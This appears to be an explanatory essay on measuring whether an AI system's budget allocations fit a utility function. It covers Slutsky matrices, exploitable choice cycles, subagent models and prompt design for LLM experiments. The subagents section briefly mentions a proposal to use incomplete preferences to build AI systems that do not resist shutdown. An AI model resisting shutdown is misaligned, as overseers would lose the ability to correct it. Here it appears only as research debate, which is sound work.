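| Start | (1, 1, 1) | 100.00 |
| Sandwiches have doubled | (1, 2, 1) | 127.79 |
| Coffee has doubled | (2, 2, 1) | 163.30 |
| Sandwiches have returned | (2, 1, 1) | 124.08 |
| Coffee has returned | (1, 1, 1) | 94.28 |

Adding about 6 per cent to exact compensation, spread over the whole loop, would bring the last entry to 100 and complete the Ville cycle.

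Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, valued Ville cycles because, unlike Slutsky symmetry, they describe behaviour. Jerison (1989), in *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand and Ville Cycles*, uses the cycles to measure how far a buyer is from maximising a utility function. The faster real income can rise along a cycle, the further the buyer is from maximising, and this rate is related to the degree of asymmetry in the Slutsky matrix.

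Jerison and Jerison, in *Commodity Aggregation and Slutysky Asymmetry*, find that grouping goods can enlarge or eliminate the observed inconsistency. The assistant's inconsistency is no longer observable if an experimenter treats coffee and sandwiches as a single good called lunch and always moves their prices together. The fraction it spends on juice then stays at a quarter, so the experimenter can't distinguish it from a fixed-share buyer.

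### When can someone exploit the failure?

Dependence on the route costs the assistant nothing if the office sets a new budget each morning and the staff eat the lunch. It causes a real loss when the assistant keeps its goods from one choice to the next, as a portfolio manager does. Suppose it owns 37.5 coffees, 37.5 sandwiches and 25 juices as tradable stock. Whenever prices change, it trades at the posted prices until it holds the bundle that its demand function gives for a budget equal to the stock's current value. A price change alters this budget by exactly the amount needed to keep the same stock affordable, so compensation happens automatically.

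A trader who sets the prices can then lead the assistant around the loop in the table. Every exchange is at the posted price and follows the assistant's own rule, but after one lap the assistant has about 35.4 coffees, 35.4 sandwiches and 23.6 juices, and the trader has the rest. After ten laps, the assistant would have 55 per cent of its original stock.

The trader needs a good deal of control for this to work. Going round the loop in the opposite direction gives the assistant about 6 per cent more stock, so the trader has to know the direction of the asymmetry. The prices also have to move in small steps. With steps of one cent, the assistant finishes with stock worth about 94.50 dollars. If each price instead doubles or halves in one jump, and the assistant trades only after each jump, it finishes with stock worth 117.93 dollars. This gain comes from negative semi-definiteness. An assistant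 that shifts towards goods that have become relatively cheap profits from every large price movement, and in this case the profit exceeds the loss from asymmetry. Small steps mean hundreds of exchanges, so even a modest fee on each could make the scheme unprofitable.

Failures of negative semi-definiteness are easier to exploit than failures of symmetry. Hosoya's buyer with the sum-of-squares score passes the symmetry test but buys its two goods in proportion to their prices, so it holds more of the more expensive one. At prices (2, 1) and a budget of 10, it holds (4, 2). If the two prices swap, those goods are worth 8, and the buyer exchanges them for (1.6, 3.2). If the prices swap back, its goods are worth 6.4, and it exchanges them for (2.56, 1.28). After two trades, it has 36 per cent less of each good than it started with. A buyer that satisfies WARP cannot lose in this way when prices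 alternate between two sets, so a trader needs a loop of at least three sets of prices to profit from the assistant with c = 0.5.

### How large is a failure?

A yes-or-no verdict on an estimated Slutsky matrix S is of limited use, so Aguiar and Serrano measure the size of a failure by the smallest correction that would remove it. This correction is the matrix E with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) such that S + E is symmetric, negative semi-definite and singular at the price vector p, meaning that (S + E)p = 0.

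The best correction has three parts, which can be computed in turn:

1. Replace each mirrored pair of entries with its average, which makes the matrix symmetric.
2. Make the smallest symmetric change after which the matrix gives zero when multiplied by p. A change is necessary here if the buyer suffers from money illusion.
3. Split the result into independent directions of price change, known as eigenvectors, and set the response to zero in any direction where purchases move with prices.

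The squares of the three corrections' sizes add up to the square of the total, so a user can see how much each failure contributes. For the assistant with c = 0.5, the first step changes six entries by 6.25 each, a correction of size √(6 × 6.25²), or about 15.3. The averaged matrix already satisfies the other two requirements, so the later steps change nothing. The size of S is about 51.6, and the correction is about 30 per cent of that.

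| c | Bundle | S_12 | S_21 | Symmetry correction | Negative semi-definiteness correction | Total relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (50, 50, 0) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (37.5, 37.5, 25) | 7.8 | 20.3 | 15.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | (25, 25, 50) | −6.3 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 0 | 49% |
| 1.5 | (12.5, 12.5, 75) | −17.2 | 20.3 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 66% |

These figures are for one budget, whereas Aguiar and Serrano define the measure over a range of prices and budgets by adding up the squared corrections across it. They prove that if the correction across the range is small enough, there is a utility-maximising demand function close to the observed one. The proof does not establish how small the correction must be, so 30 per cent cannot be converted into a number of misallocated dollars.

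The percentage also depends on how the goods are counted, although Aguiar and Serrano describe it as unit-free. If juice came in packs of ten at 10 dollars a pack, the same purchases would give 22 per cent instead of 30. Their alternative avoids this by multiplying each entry S_ij by the prices of both goods, which puts the matrix in dollars. Every price in the example is 1 dollar when juice is sold singly, so the dollar version gives 30 per cent either way. An experimenter comparing two AI systems on wells and school meals, which are counted in very different units, would do better to use the dollar version.

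### Unequal attention to prices

A buyer with perfectly ordinary tastes can have an asymmetric matrix if it notices some prices more than others. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, models a consumer who carries a default price for each good, such as its long-run average, and adjusts only part of the way when the actual price differs. The perceived price of good j is

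m_j · (actual price) + (1 − m_j) · (default price)

where the attention m_j lies between 0 and 1. The consumer plans its purchases using perceived prices and then corrects the plan to meet the true budget. Gabaix compares this to a shopper who learns at the till that the basket costs 101 dollars, has only 100, and puts a few things back.

When actual prices equal the defaults, the resulting matrix has a simple form. Each entry is the entry for a fully attentive consumer multiplied by the attention paid to the price that changed:

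S_ij = m_j · (attentive S_ij)

In the two-good office example, with coffee at 2 dollars and sandwiches at 3, the attentive matrix had a 5 in both off-diagonal positions. Suppose the assistant pays full attention to the coffee price and half attention to the sandwich price. The sandwich column halves, so S_12 falls to 2.5 while S_21 stays at 5.

Symmetry can fail with only two goods here because homogeneity also fails. If all prices and the budget rise by 1 per cent, the assistant registers the full increase for coffee but only half for sandwiches. Coffee then seems relatively more expensive, so the assistant buys 0.075 fewer cups and 0.05 more sandwiches, although it can afford exactly what it could before. The Slutsky norm divides this failure equally between asymmetry and money illusion, and the total correction is about 26 per cent of the matrix's size.

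The asymmetry also measures relative attention. S_12/S_21 equals m_2/m_1, so the ratio of 2.5 to 5 means the assistant is half as attentive to sandwich prices as to coffee prices. With three goods, the inattention model can be refuted, because it requires S_12/S_21 × S_23/S_32 × S_31/S_13 to equal 1. For the assistant with c = 0.5, the product is about −0.05. Inattention can shrink a response but cannot reverse its sign, so it cannot explain why a higher juice price raises coffee purchases while a higher coffee price lowers juice purchases. That assistant also shows no money illusion, which is separate evidence against inattention.

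Gabaix cites field studies in which shoppers responded about 35 per cent as strongly to a sales tax as to posted prices, and car buyers gave fuel costs 72 per cent of full weight in one study and close to full weight in another. He notes that research on estimating Slutsky matrices had not yet explored the role of inconspicuous prices. A language model might likewise respond weakly to a price in the middle of a long prompt. An experimenter could test this conjecture by moving the price to a more prominent position and checking whether the entries in its column of the matrix grow in magnitude.

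The corrected matrix doesn't necessarily describe the assistant's underlying preferences. In the half-attention example, the smallest correction gives off-diagonal entries of 4.2, while the attentive matrix has 5. Aguiar and Serrano also note that, for a consumer who ignores one price completely, the nearest matrix that passes the test is closer to the observed choices than the matrix of the attentive consumer from whom Gabaix's model starts. Working out what the assistant would buy if it noticed every price therefore requires a theory of its mistakes as well as a measure of their size.

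### Several members with one budget

An asymmetric matrix can also come from a group whose members are each consistent. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, study households that choose efficiently, which means that no other affordable purchase would benefit one member without harming another. A household of two then behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weight μ represents their relative bargaining power and may depend on prices and the budget.

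If μ were constant, the weighted sum would be an ordinary utility function and the matrix would be symmetric. When a price change also shifts bargaining power, the matrix gains an extra term:

S_ij = Σ_ij + u_i · v_j

Σ is the symmetric matrix when μ is held constant, u_i is the change in purchases of good i when power shifts towards one member, and v_j is the shift in power caused by a compensated change in the price of good j. The matrix with entries u_i v_j has rank one because every row is a multiple of v. So two efficient bargainers produce a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one, and a household of k members produces a symmetric matrix plus one of rank at most k − 1.

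The office assistant with c = 0.5 fits this description exactly. It buys what two people sharing the budget would buy if one divided any money equally between coffee and sandwiches and the other bought only juice. The juice drinker's share of the budget is c·p_2/(p_1 + p_2), which is a quarter at equal prices. Moving one percentage point of the budget to the juice drinker adds one juice and removes half a coffee and half a sandwich. A one-cent rise in the price of coffee lowers the juice drinker's share by an eighth of a percentage point, and a one-cent rise in the price of sandwiches raises it by the same amount. Subtracting the products of these effects from S leaves a symmetric matrix, the same matrix as for the buyer with fixed shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent. Both people have utility functions, and the whole asymmetry comes from the rule that divides money between them.

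Browning and Chiappori tested their theory on surveys of household spending in Canada. The data rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. The data on couples also rejected income pooling, the hypothesis that spending depends on a household's total income and not on who receives it, but none of the restrictions of the efficient-household model. The contrast between couples and single people is good evidence that an asymmetric matrix can reflect a group of decision-makers rather than one person's confusion.

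The rank condition for two efficient bargainers can be tested only with at least five goods. If S is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix, the difference between S and its transpose has rank at most 2. That rank is always even, and budget exhaustion and homogeneity keep it below the number of goods. With three or four goods it can therefore only be 0 or 2, so any asymmetry is compatible with two efficient bargainers. With five goods it could be 4, which would contradict the theory. By the same count, the test needs at least seven goods for three bargainers and 2k + 1 for k bargainers.

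Passing the rank test is evidence of efficient bargaining only if other kinds of household would fail it. *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) examines two partners who spend their own incomes separately, each taking the other's purchases as given. If both contribute to every shared good, the departure from symmetry has rank at most 2 instead of 1, so five goods can in principle distinguish the two cases. The distinction is not always available, because partners with identical preferences produce a departure of rank at most 1, and for one common family of preferences, Cobb–Douglas, it disappears. If one partner contributes nothing to some shared good, the rank will generally be higher than 2. A rank of 2 also fits three efficient bargainers, so the rank is not a reliable count of the household's members.

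The members may even be the same consumer at different times. Aguiar and Serrano consider a consumer who spreads a budget over three periods and always gives extra weight to the present. The consumer plans all three periods at the start but abandons the plan in the second. In their numerical example, this consumer violates only symmetry. The consumer satisfies WARP and has no money illusion, so every pair of choices looks consistent.

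### Subagents

Some writers on AI alignment have proposed modelling an AI system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes his earlier view that markets and other systems can avoid exploitation without maximising a single utility function, and that such systems resemble committees whose members can veto changes. He illustrates this with two people choosing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy last and the other ranks it first. Each vetoes any trade they dislike, so the pair will exchange neither mushroom for anchovy nor anchovy for pepperoni.

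Wentworth then argues against his earlier view. The two could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. Once no such contract is left to sign, the pair acts like a single utility maximiser. A critic replied to the post that the contract is unnecessary. The pair could keep its incomplete preferences and refuse any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for both members and better for one. Wentworth objects that this requires knowing in advance which trades will be on offer, and the critic answers that probabilities over future offers would be enough. The disagreement matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI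 systems that do not resist being shut down.

Neither side discusses Slutsky matrices, and Browning and Chiappori wrote about families, so what follows is inference. If an AI system contained subagents that divided a budget efficiently, and their influence shifted with prices, its Slutsky matrix should have the same form as a household's, which is a symmetric matrix plus a low-rank one that makes the sum asymmetric. Finding this form would be consistent with subagents but wouldn't prove they exist, since a single process with an unusual spending rule could produce the same matrix. A symmetric matrix wouldn't rule out subagents either, because a committee whose members have constant weights also produces one.

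Wentworth's argument also gives a reason why weights might become constant. When the trader leads the coffee drinker and the juice drinker around the loop of prices, both lose about 6 per cent of what they started with. They could avoid the loss by agreeing to fix the juice drinker's share at a quarter, and the pair would then have a utility function. Whether they would agree depends on what prices they expect. The juice drinker would give up a larger share whenever sandwiches were expensive, and might refuse if high sandwich prices seemed likely.

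The choice of a committee with vetoes depends on what it already holds, so it may give two answers to the same prices and budget. If it does, it has no demand function x(p, w) from which to compute a Slutsky matrix. An experimenter can check for this by repeating a budget question from a different starting bundle.

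## How can an AI system be given the choices the test needs?

A language model has no shopping history, so an experimenter has to supply the goods, the prices and the budget. Almost any goods will do if the model can divide them finely. If the budget is 40 working hours, the price of a task is the time each page takes. Matching can set prices for donations. If a sponsor adds a dollar to every dollar given to a cause, each dollar the cause receives costs the donor 50 cents. A symmetry test needs at least three goods, and the example here uses processor hours for three research projects.

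### Wording the question

A question might read as follows:

> You manage computing for a research institute. You have 1,200 dollars to buy processor hours for three projects: protein folding at 2 dollars an hour, weather forecasting at 3 dollars and translation at 4 dollars. You can buy any quantity, to two decimal places. Spend the whole budget, because unspent money is lost. All projects use the same hardware, and a lottery set the prices. Reply with the number of hours you buy for each project.

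The first sentence gives the model a role. Andrews recommends using one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. The role also determines whose preferences the test measures. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker, so their results describe a simulated person.

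The model has to answer in hours because percentages would make the test too easy. A model that always replied "50, 30 and 20 per cent", whatever the prices, would make the same choices as a buyer with fixed budget shares and so pass every check.

It also leaves the model free to name any quantities. Chen and colleagues tried a version with 11 listed options, and a study of moral questions by the economist Avner Seror used lists of 100 because the models of October 2024 often got the arithmetic wrong when they had to meet a constraint themselves. Current models can do this arithmetic, and a list would often leave out the small adjustments the experimenter needs to calculate slopes. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues also asked the model three comprehension questions, 25 times each, which is an easy way to rule out a misread task.

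Each question should go to the model in a fresh context that contains none of its other answers. Otherwise the model could copy its first allocation or make later ones consistent with earlier ones.

### Seven questions for one matrix

The Slutsky matrix can be measured directly if the experimenter compensates the model in the question itself. Let x be the model's answer at prices p and budget w. Raise the price of good j by a small amount h, and raise the budget by h·x_j so that the old bundle is still just affordable. The quantity of good i then changes by about

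h·∂x_i/∂p_j + h·x_j·∂x_i/∂w = h·S_ij

so dividing the change by h gives an estimate of S_ij. One follow-up question yields a whole column of the matrix.

Moving each price both up and down by h and dividing the difference between the two answers by 2h is more accurate than only moving it up. For example, a consistent buyer whose utility is the sum of the square roots of the three quantities has S_12 and S_21 both equal to 56.8 at the prices above. With h at 10 cents, upward changes alone give 56.4 and 56.7, a small asymmetry caused entirely by the size of the step. Using both directions gives 56.8 for each.

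The full list for three goods is below. The last column shows the answers of a buyer that always spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the budget on folding, weather and translation.

| Question | Prices per hour | Budget | Hours bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting point | 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 | 1,200 | 300.00, 120.00, 60.00 |
| 2. Folding up | 2.10, 3.00, 4.00 | 1,230 | 292.86, 123.00, 61.50 |
| 3. Folding down | 1.90, 3.00, 4.00 | 1,170 | 307.89, 117.00, 58.50 |
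| 4. Weather up | 2.00, 3.10, 4.00 | 1,212 | 303.00, 117.29, 60.60 |
| 5. Weather down | 2.00, 2.90, 4.00 | 1,188 | 297.00, 122.90, 59.40 |
| 6. Translation up | 2.00, 3.00, 4.10 | 1,206 | 301.50, 120.60, 58.83 |
| 7. Translation down | 2.00, 3.00, 3.90 | 1,194 | 298.50, 119.40, 61.23 |
| 8. Everything doubled | 4.00, 6.00, 8.00 | 2,400 | 300.00, 120.00, 60.00 |
| 9. Question 1 in cents | 200, 300, 400 | 120,000 | 300.00, 120.00, 60.00 |

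From questions 2 and 3, the response of weather hours to the price of folding is S_21 = (123 − 117)/0.20 = 30. From questions 4 and 5, the response of folding hours to the price of weather is S_12 = (303 − 297)/0.20 = 30. The other two pairs also match, at 15 and 6, and the diagonal entries are about −75, −28 and −12. If the budget and homogeneity checks hold, negative semi-definiteness requires only two conditions on the folding and weather entries. S_11 and S_22 must not be positive, and their product must be at least the square of the average of S_12 and S_21. Both conditions hold here, since S_11 and S_22 are negative and their product is about 75 × 28 = 2,100, which is more than 30² = 900.

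Measuring price responses and budget responses separately would take two more questions. It would also multiply any error in the budget response by the quantity in the bundle. If the bundle contains 300 folding hours, an error of 0.01 hours per dollar becomes an error of 3 in S_21.

The compensated design is weakest at question 1, because the answer sets every later budget. If the model happened to answer 310 folding hours instead of its usual 300, S_21 would be 31 while S_12 stayed at 30. The experimenter should therefore average many answers to question 1 to set the starting bundle before writing questions 2 to 7.

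Checking budget exhaustion and homogeneity doesn't require calculating any slopes. The budget check multiplies the quantities in each answer by their prices and compares the total with the budget. The homogeneity check compares the answers to questions 1, 8 and 9. A model that answers question 9 differently is reacting to the size of the numbers. If only the answer to question 8 differs, the model may be treating the dollar amounts as information, for example about how large the institute is.

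These nine questions are less suitable for a GARP test. In questions 2 to 7, the starting bundle costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews points out that with such exact ties, the critical cost efficiency index, a common score for consistency with GARP, can be perfect even though GARP fails. He proves that this has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the budget is fixed or independent of the prices, the model spends each budget in full, and each answer depends only on its own question. A second batch of questions with random prices would meet these conditions.

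### Prices that carry information

If the Slutsky matrix is asymmetric, the model may have no utility function, or something besides the price may have changed between questions.

An AI system can take a higher price as a sign of better quality. For example, the fixed-share buyer might take a 10-cent rise in the price of folding hours to mean better hardware and move one percentage point of its budget from weather to folding, then do the opposite when the price falls. S_21 would then be −10 instead of 30, while S_12 would still be 30. The buyer has an ordinary utility function for any given quality of hardware, but the quality it perceives changes with the price. Question 8 would reveal this if the buyer judges quality by the price in dollars, but not if it compares each price with the others. Experimenters can control for this by stating that the hardware is identical, holding the list price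 constant, and changing what the institute pays through a randomly assigned subsidy.

The price may also change what the model assumes about details left out of the question. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper facing 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the usual level. They also had the model fill in missing details. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of competing products and the number of days until the product expired. The simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices, whereas human participants who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose.

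Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguity. "The price is 4 dollars" could mean that someone has set the price at 4 dollars, or that a shopper happened to find it at that price, which would be evidence about the shop. Adding details to the question gives only limited help. When they fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, because the extra detail dominated the decision. Telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range worked better, and reduced prediction errors for every model they tried, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent.

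In Gui and Toubia's experiment, the model was predicting a customer who did not know about the random draw. In a test of the model's own choices, the experimenter has to tell the model about the draw, which reveals that it is in an experiment. Experimenters usually try to avoid this. Running one batch with the sentence about the lottery and one without would show how much the sentence affects the model's choices. The experimenter can also use Gui and Toubia's diagnostic and ask, in separate contexts, how urgent each project is at each set of prices. If the answers change with the prices, the allocations are probably confounded. To keep the statement about the lottery true, the experimenter should draw the starting prices at random and randomly assign a question to each context.

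### Enough, or too much

A project may need only so many hours. A model that has bought enough might leave money unspent, but the question tells it not to, and the extra purchases then distort the matrix in a recognisable way. Take a buyer with an ideal bundle b whose utility falls with the squared distance from it. If it must spend exactly w at prices p, its Slutsky matrix is

S = −λ(I − pp'/(p·p)), where λ = (p·b − w)/(p·p)

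and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the ideal costs more than the budget, λ is positive and both Slutsky conditions hold. When the budget is more than enough, λ is negative. The matrix is still symmetric, but every sign has flipped. With an ideal of 20 hours for each project and all prices at 1 dollar, S_11 is −6.7 at a budget of 30 dollars and +6.7 at a budget of 90. The buyer with 90 dollars buys more of whatever becomes expensive, because that uses up money it would rather not spend.

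Satiation can therefore look like a severe failure of negative semi-definiteness. An experimenter can control for this by repeating the batch with a smaller budget and checking whether the signs return to normal. A separate batch in which the model can hand money back would show where it would have stopped spending.

An outcome that the model prefers less of causes a different problem. If the third project were covert surveillance, the model might buy none of it at any price. Its row and column in the Slutsky matrix would then be all zeros, and symmetry would hold automatically because the test would effectively cover only two goods. The experimenter can offer the opposite outcome, such as hours of work on protecting people from surveillance, or replace the budget with one that allows for an ideal amount.

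### Order and wording

Models often favour an option because of its position in a list. If folding always comes first, this bias has the same effect as a stronger preference for folding, and the Slutsky matrix can still be symmetric. If the order changes from one question to the next, the same bias looks like inconsistency. It is therefore best to keep the order fixed within a batch and repeat the batch in all six possible orders.

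*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* isolates these effects with two controls in a choice between investment portfolios. The first offers the same portfolio under two labels, which a model without label bias should choose equally often. The second adds a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two, which should not change the odds between those two. In the computing example, the experimenter could list two identical projects at the same price and check whether their average hours differ, or add a project that does the same work as folding at twice the price and check whether the other quantities change.

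Testing whether wording affects the system's choices requires a separate comparison. Chen and colleagues stated the same exchange rate both as units per point and as points per unit, which left the available bundles unchanged. The computing question could likewise give each price as dollars per hour or as hours per dollar.

An experimenter can also check the whole procedure on an agent whose priorities are known. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) builds such agents by writing the priorities into their instructions, then checks whether their choices reflect them. Here, the experimenter could instruct a model to spend fixed shares of its budget and ask it all nine questions. If the estimated matrix is still asymmetric, the problem is in the questions or the model's arithmetic, and failing the test without the instruction would be weak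 evidence that the model's choices don't fit a utility function.

### Negative prices

*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) adapts budgets to questions where a higher answer is not always better, such as how strongly to agree that "policies should support disadvantaged groups." In its priced survey method, a respondent answers the same questions on a numerical scale over repeated rounds. Each round sets a price for each answer and requires the total cost to equal a budget. The respondent cannot give their ideal answer to every question, and their compromises show which answers matter most to them.

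Ordinary prices would only ever push answers down from the ideal. Seror therefore measures the answers from different corners of the scale. Suppose there are two questions, each with a scale from 0 to 10, both prices are 1 and the budget is 6. Measured from the corner (0, 0), the constraint is x_1 + x_2 = 6, and a higher answer to one question requires a lower answer to the other. Measured from (10, 0), the first answer counts by its distance from 10:

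(10 − x_1) + x_2 = 6, or −x_1 + x_2 = −4

The first answer now has a negative price. Raising that answer by a point allows an extra point on the second, so the two answers have to rise or fall together.

Suppose the respondent's ideal is (7, 5) and they choose the closest point available. They answer (4, 2) in the first round and (8, 4) in the second. Seror assumes that moving any single answer towards its ideal never makes the respondent worse off. The first round then implies that both ideal answers are at least as high as (4, 2) or both are at least as low. The second implies that the ideal lies up and to the left of (8, 4), or down and to the right. So the ideal must lie either where x_1 is between 4 and 8 and x_2 is at least 4, or where x_1 is at least 8 and x_2 is between 2 and 4. Rounds from other corners narrow this down. In a survey of 469 French respondents, 19 such rounds confined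 the median person's ideal to less than 1 per cent of the possible answers.

Without the assumption that more is better, any set of responses would fit a respondent who likes all answers equally. The assumption that respondents move towards their ideal rules out this explanation, so the test can still detect inconsistent choices. For each candidate ideal, the analyst sets aside the rounds that point elsewhere, reverses the signs of prices as needed so that the remaining rounds all point towards the candidate, and finds the largest group of them that satisfies GARP. The respondent's score is the largest fraction of rounds that any single ideal can explain. In the French survey, the average score was 0.82, or about 15 of the 19 rounds.

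In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models to respond to five moral statements with whole numbers from 0 to 5. One statement concerned whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered one round without restrictions, then 160 rounds with budgets, five for each of the 32 corners. If a model's unrestricted answer was within the budget from some corner, Seror switched to the opposite corner so that the budget would force a compromise. When a model refused or gave an unusable reply, he repeated the request up to twice, then left the round blank if the model still gave no usable answer. Blanks are a bigger problem in the nine-question design, where a blank on question 2 or 3 removes the two-sided estimate of a column.

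Some models' responses described the choice as random, and several models chose "Option 1" every time. Because the list was reshuffled for each choice, always taking the first option amounted to choosing at random, which Seror's statistical test could detect. With a fixed order, the same habit could look like a stable preference.

### Who is choosing?

The theory concerns a single chooser, and it isn't obvious what that is for a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several candidates that philosophers have proposed for the individual in a language model, including the trained model as a whole, the hardware that runs it, and the model as it takes part in one conversation. It adds two based on personas, the characters a model adopts to suit the context. The experimenter must decide which answers belong in the same Slutsky matrix, but doesn't have to settle the philosophical question.

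Averaging the choices of different choosers can create an asymmetry that none of them has. Suppose a model adopts one of two consistent personas in each fresh context, equally often, and every price is 1 dollar. The first persona buys 40 folding hours and would spend any extra money on weather. The second buys 20 folding hours and would spend any extra money on translation. Both buy 30 weather hours. When the price of folding rises by a cent, the experimenter adds 30 cents to the budget to compensate for the average purchase of 30 hours. The first persona needed 40 cents, so it is 10 cents short and cuts weather by a tenth of an hour. The second needed only 20 cents and spends the surplus on translation. Average weather hours fall by 0.05, which lowers S_21 by 5. When the price of weather rises instead, the compensation is right for both personas because they buy the same amount, so S_12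 is unaffected and no longer equals S_21.

Fresh contexts make it hard to detect whether the chooser changes between contexts, because the model answers at only one budget in each. Kono shows that symmetry of the average Slutsky matrix is untestable in survey data with the same limitation. In such data, economists see how purchases are distributed across people at each budget but never follow one person between budgets. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) reaches a similar result for data on the average and spread of purchases. Giving the model a fixed role makes it more plausible that every context contains the same chooser. The experimenter can also ask all the questions within single conversations, in random order, and compare the results with those from fresh contexts. Single conversations keep the persona more stable but let the model see its earlier answers.

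The simplest chooser to test, and the one the nine questions measure, is a fixed version of the model with a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A claim about the trained weights alone needs more evidence, because a model cannot answer without some context. The experimenter would have to repeat the batch under many system prompts and find roughly the same matrix each time. If each prompt gives a symmetric matrix but the matrices differ, the evidence supports a utility function for each combination of weights and prompt, but not for the weights alone.

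When an agent buys things for a person, its choices may not reflect only that person's preferences. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that such an agent never observes its user's preferences directly. It infers them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic details, and its developer's design choices also affect what it buys. Running the batch with and without the user's profile would show how much the Slutsky matrix depends on the profile.

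A deployed agent with memory and tools is harder to define. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) observes that two agents with the same persona can accumulate different memories, and that an agent can keep its history when its developer replaces the underlying model. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent's working identity at any moment is what is in the text the model is processing, including anything retrieved from memory. If the agent's software fails to retrieve an instruction to favour the folding project, the instruction has no effect on a purchase. Like the committee with vetoes, the agent may then have no demand function.

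Unlike with human subjects, the experimenter can save an agent's complete state, including its memory, files and tool settings, and put each question to a separate copy. This tests the agent as it was at one moment. Asking the same questions over several weeks, with memory running normally, tests whether its preferences last. An agent that can write code might define a utility function and calculate the best bundle each time. It would pass as a complete system, but the experimenter would need to run a second batch without tools to find out whether the model is consistent on its own.

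## What can a finite set of choices show?

The Slutsky matrix is calculated from the slopes of a demand function, and a finite list of choices can't determine those slopes. The questions about processor hours measure how an order changes when a price moves 10 cents up or down. Infinitely many smooth demand functions fit the same answers, and their slopes at the starting prices can differ. So answers from a buyer with a symmetric matrix can still produce an asymmetric estimate.

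The office assistant that buys coffee, sandwiches and juice is a good test case, because its matrix is known to be asymmetric. Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know its rule, with c = 0.5, asks it seven compensated questions, starting from 100 dollars and prices of 1 dollar:

| Prices | Budget | Coffees, sandwiches, juices |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 100.00 | 37.50, 37.50, 25.00 |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | 103.75 | 35.93, 39.52, 24.70 |
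| (0.9, 1, 1) | 96.25 | 39.40, 35.46, 25.33 |
| (1, 1.1, 1) | 103.75 | 38.29, 34.81, 27.17 |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | 96.25 | 36.73, 40.81, 22.80 |
| (1, 1, 1.1) | 102.50 | 38.44, 38.44, 23.30 |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | 97.50 | 36.56, 36.56, 27.08 |

The estimated effect of the coffee price on sandwiches is (39.52 − 35.46)/0.20 = 20.3, and the effect of the sandwich price on coffee is (38.29 − 36.73)/0.20 = 7.8. Both estimates are accurate to one decimal place. Even so, some utility function explains all seven orders.

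### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967, which ties GARP to the existence of a utility function, also shows how to construct one. Let x_t be the bundle bought at prices p_t, for t from 1 to N, and suppose each bundle uses up its budget. The following statements are then equivalent:

1. The choices fit some utility function that has no flat regions.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of choices s and t.
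4. The choices fit a utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave.

In the third statement, u_t is the utility of bundle x_t and λ_t is the value of an extra dollar at the time of that choice. The inequality sets an upper limit on the utility of any other bundle x_s. If x_s would have cost 2 dollars less than x_t at the prices p_t, its utility must be at least 2λ_t lower than u_t.

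Three orders for coffee and sandwiches, each with a budget of 10 dollars, show how the numbers produce a utility function:

| Order | Prices | Bundle | Cost of order 1 | Cost of order 2 | Cost of order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 8 | 8 | 10 |

If every λ_t is 1 and u_1 = u_2 = 0, the inequalities require u_3 to be between 2 and 5. Take u_3 = 3. Each order then defines a plane, u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), and the utility of any bundle x is the height of the lowest plane at that point:

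U(x) = min{x_1 + 2x_2 − 10, 2x_1 + x_2 − 10, x_1 + x_2 − 7}

The three bundles score 0, 0 and 3, as intended. No affordable alternative scores higher, because any bundle that costs at most 10 dollars at the prices of order t has a value of at most u_t on that order's plane, and U never exceeds any of the planes. Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the same construction to infer what a machine is maximising. In its main example, a drone varies its movements to probe a radar and checks whether the radar's responses fit a utility function.

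Many utility functions fit the three orders. With u_3 = 3, the bundle (7.5, 2) scores 1.5 and (4, 4) scores 1. With u_3 = 4, (7.5, 2) still scores 1.5 but (4, 4) scores 2. The orders therefore do not determine which bundle the assistant prefers, which is why Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of possible utility functions instead of picking one.

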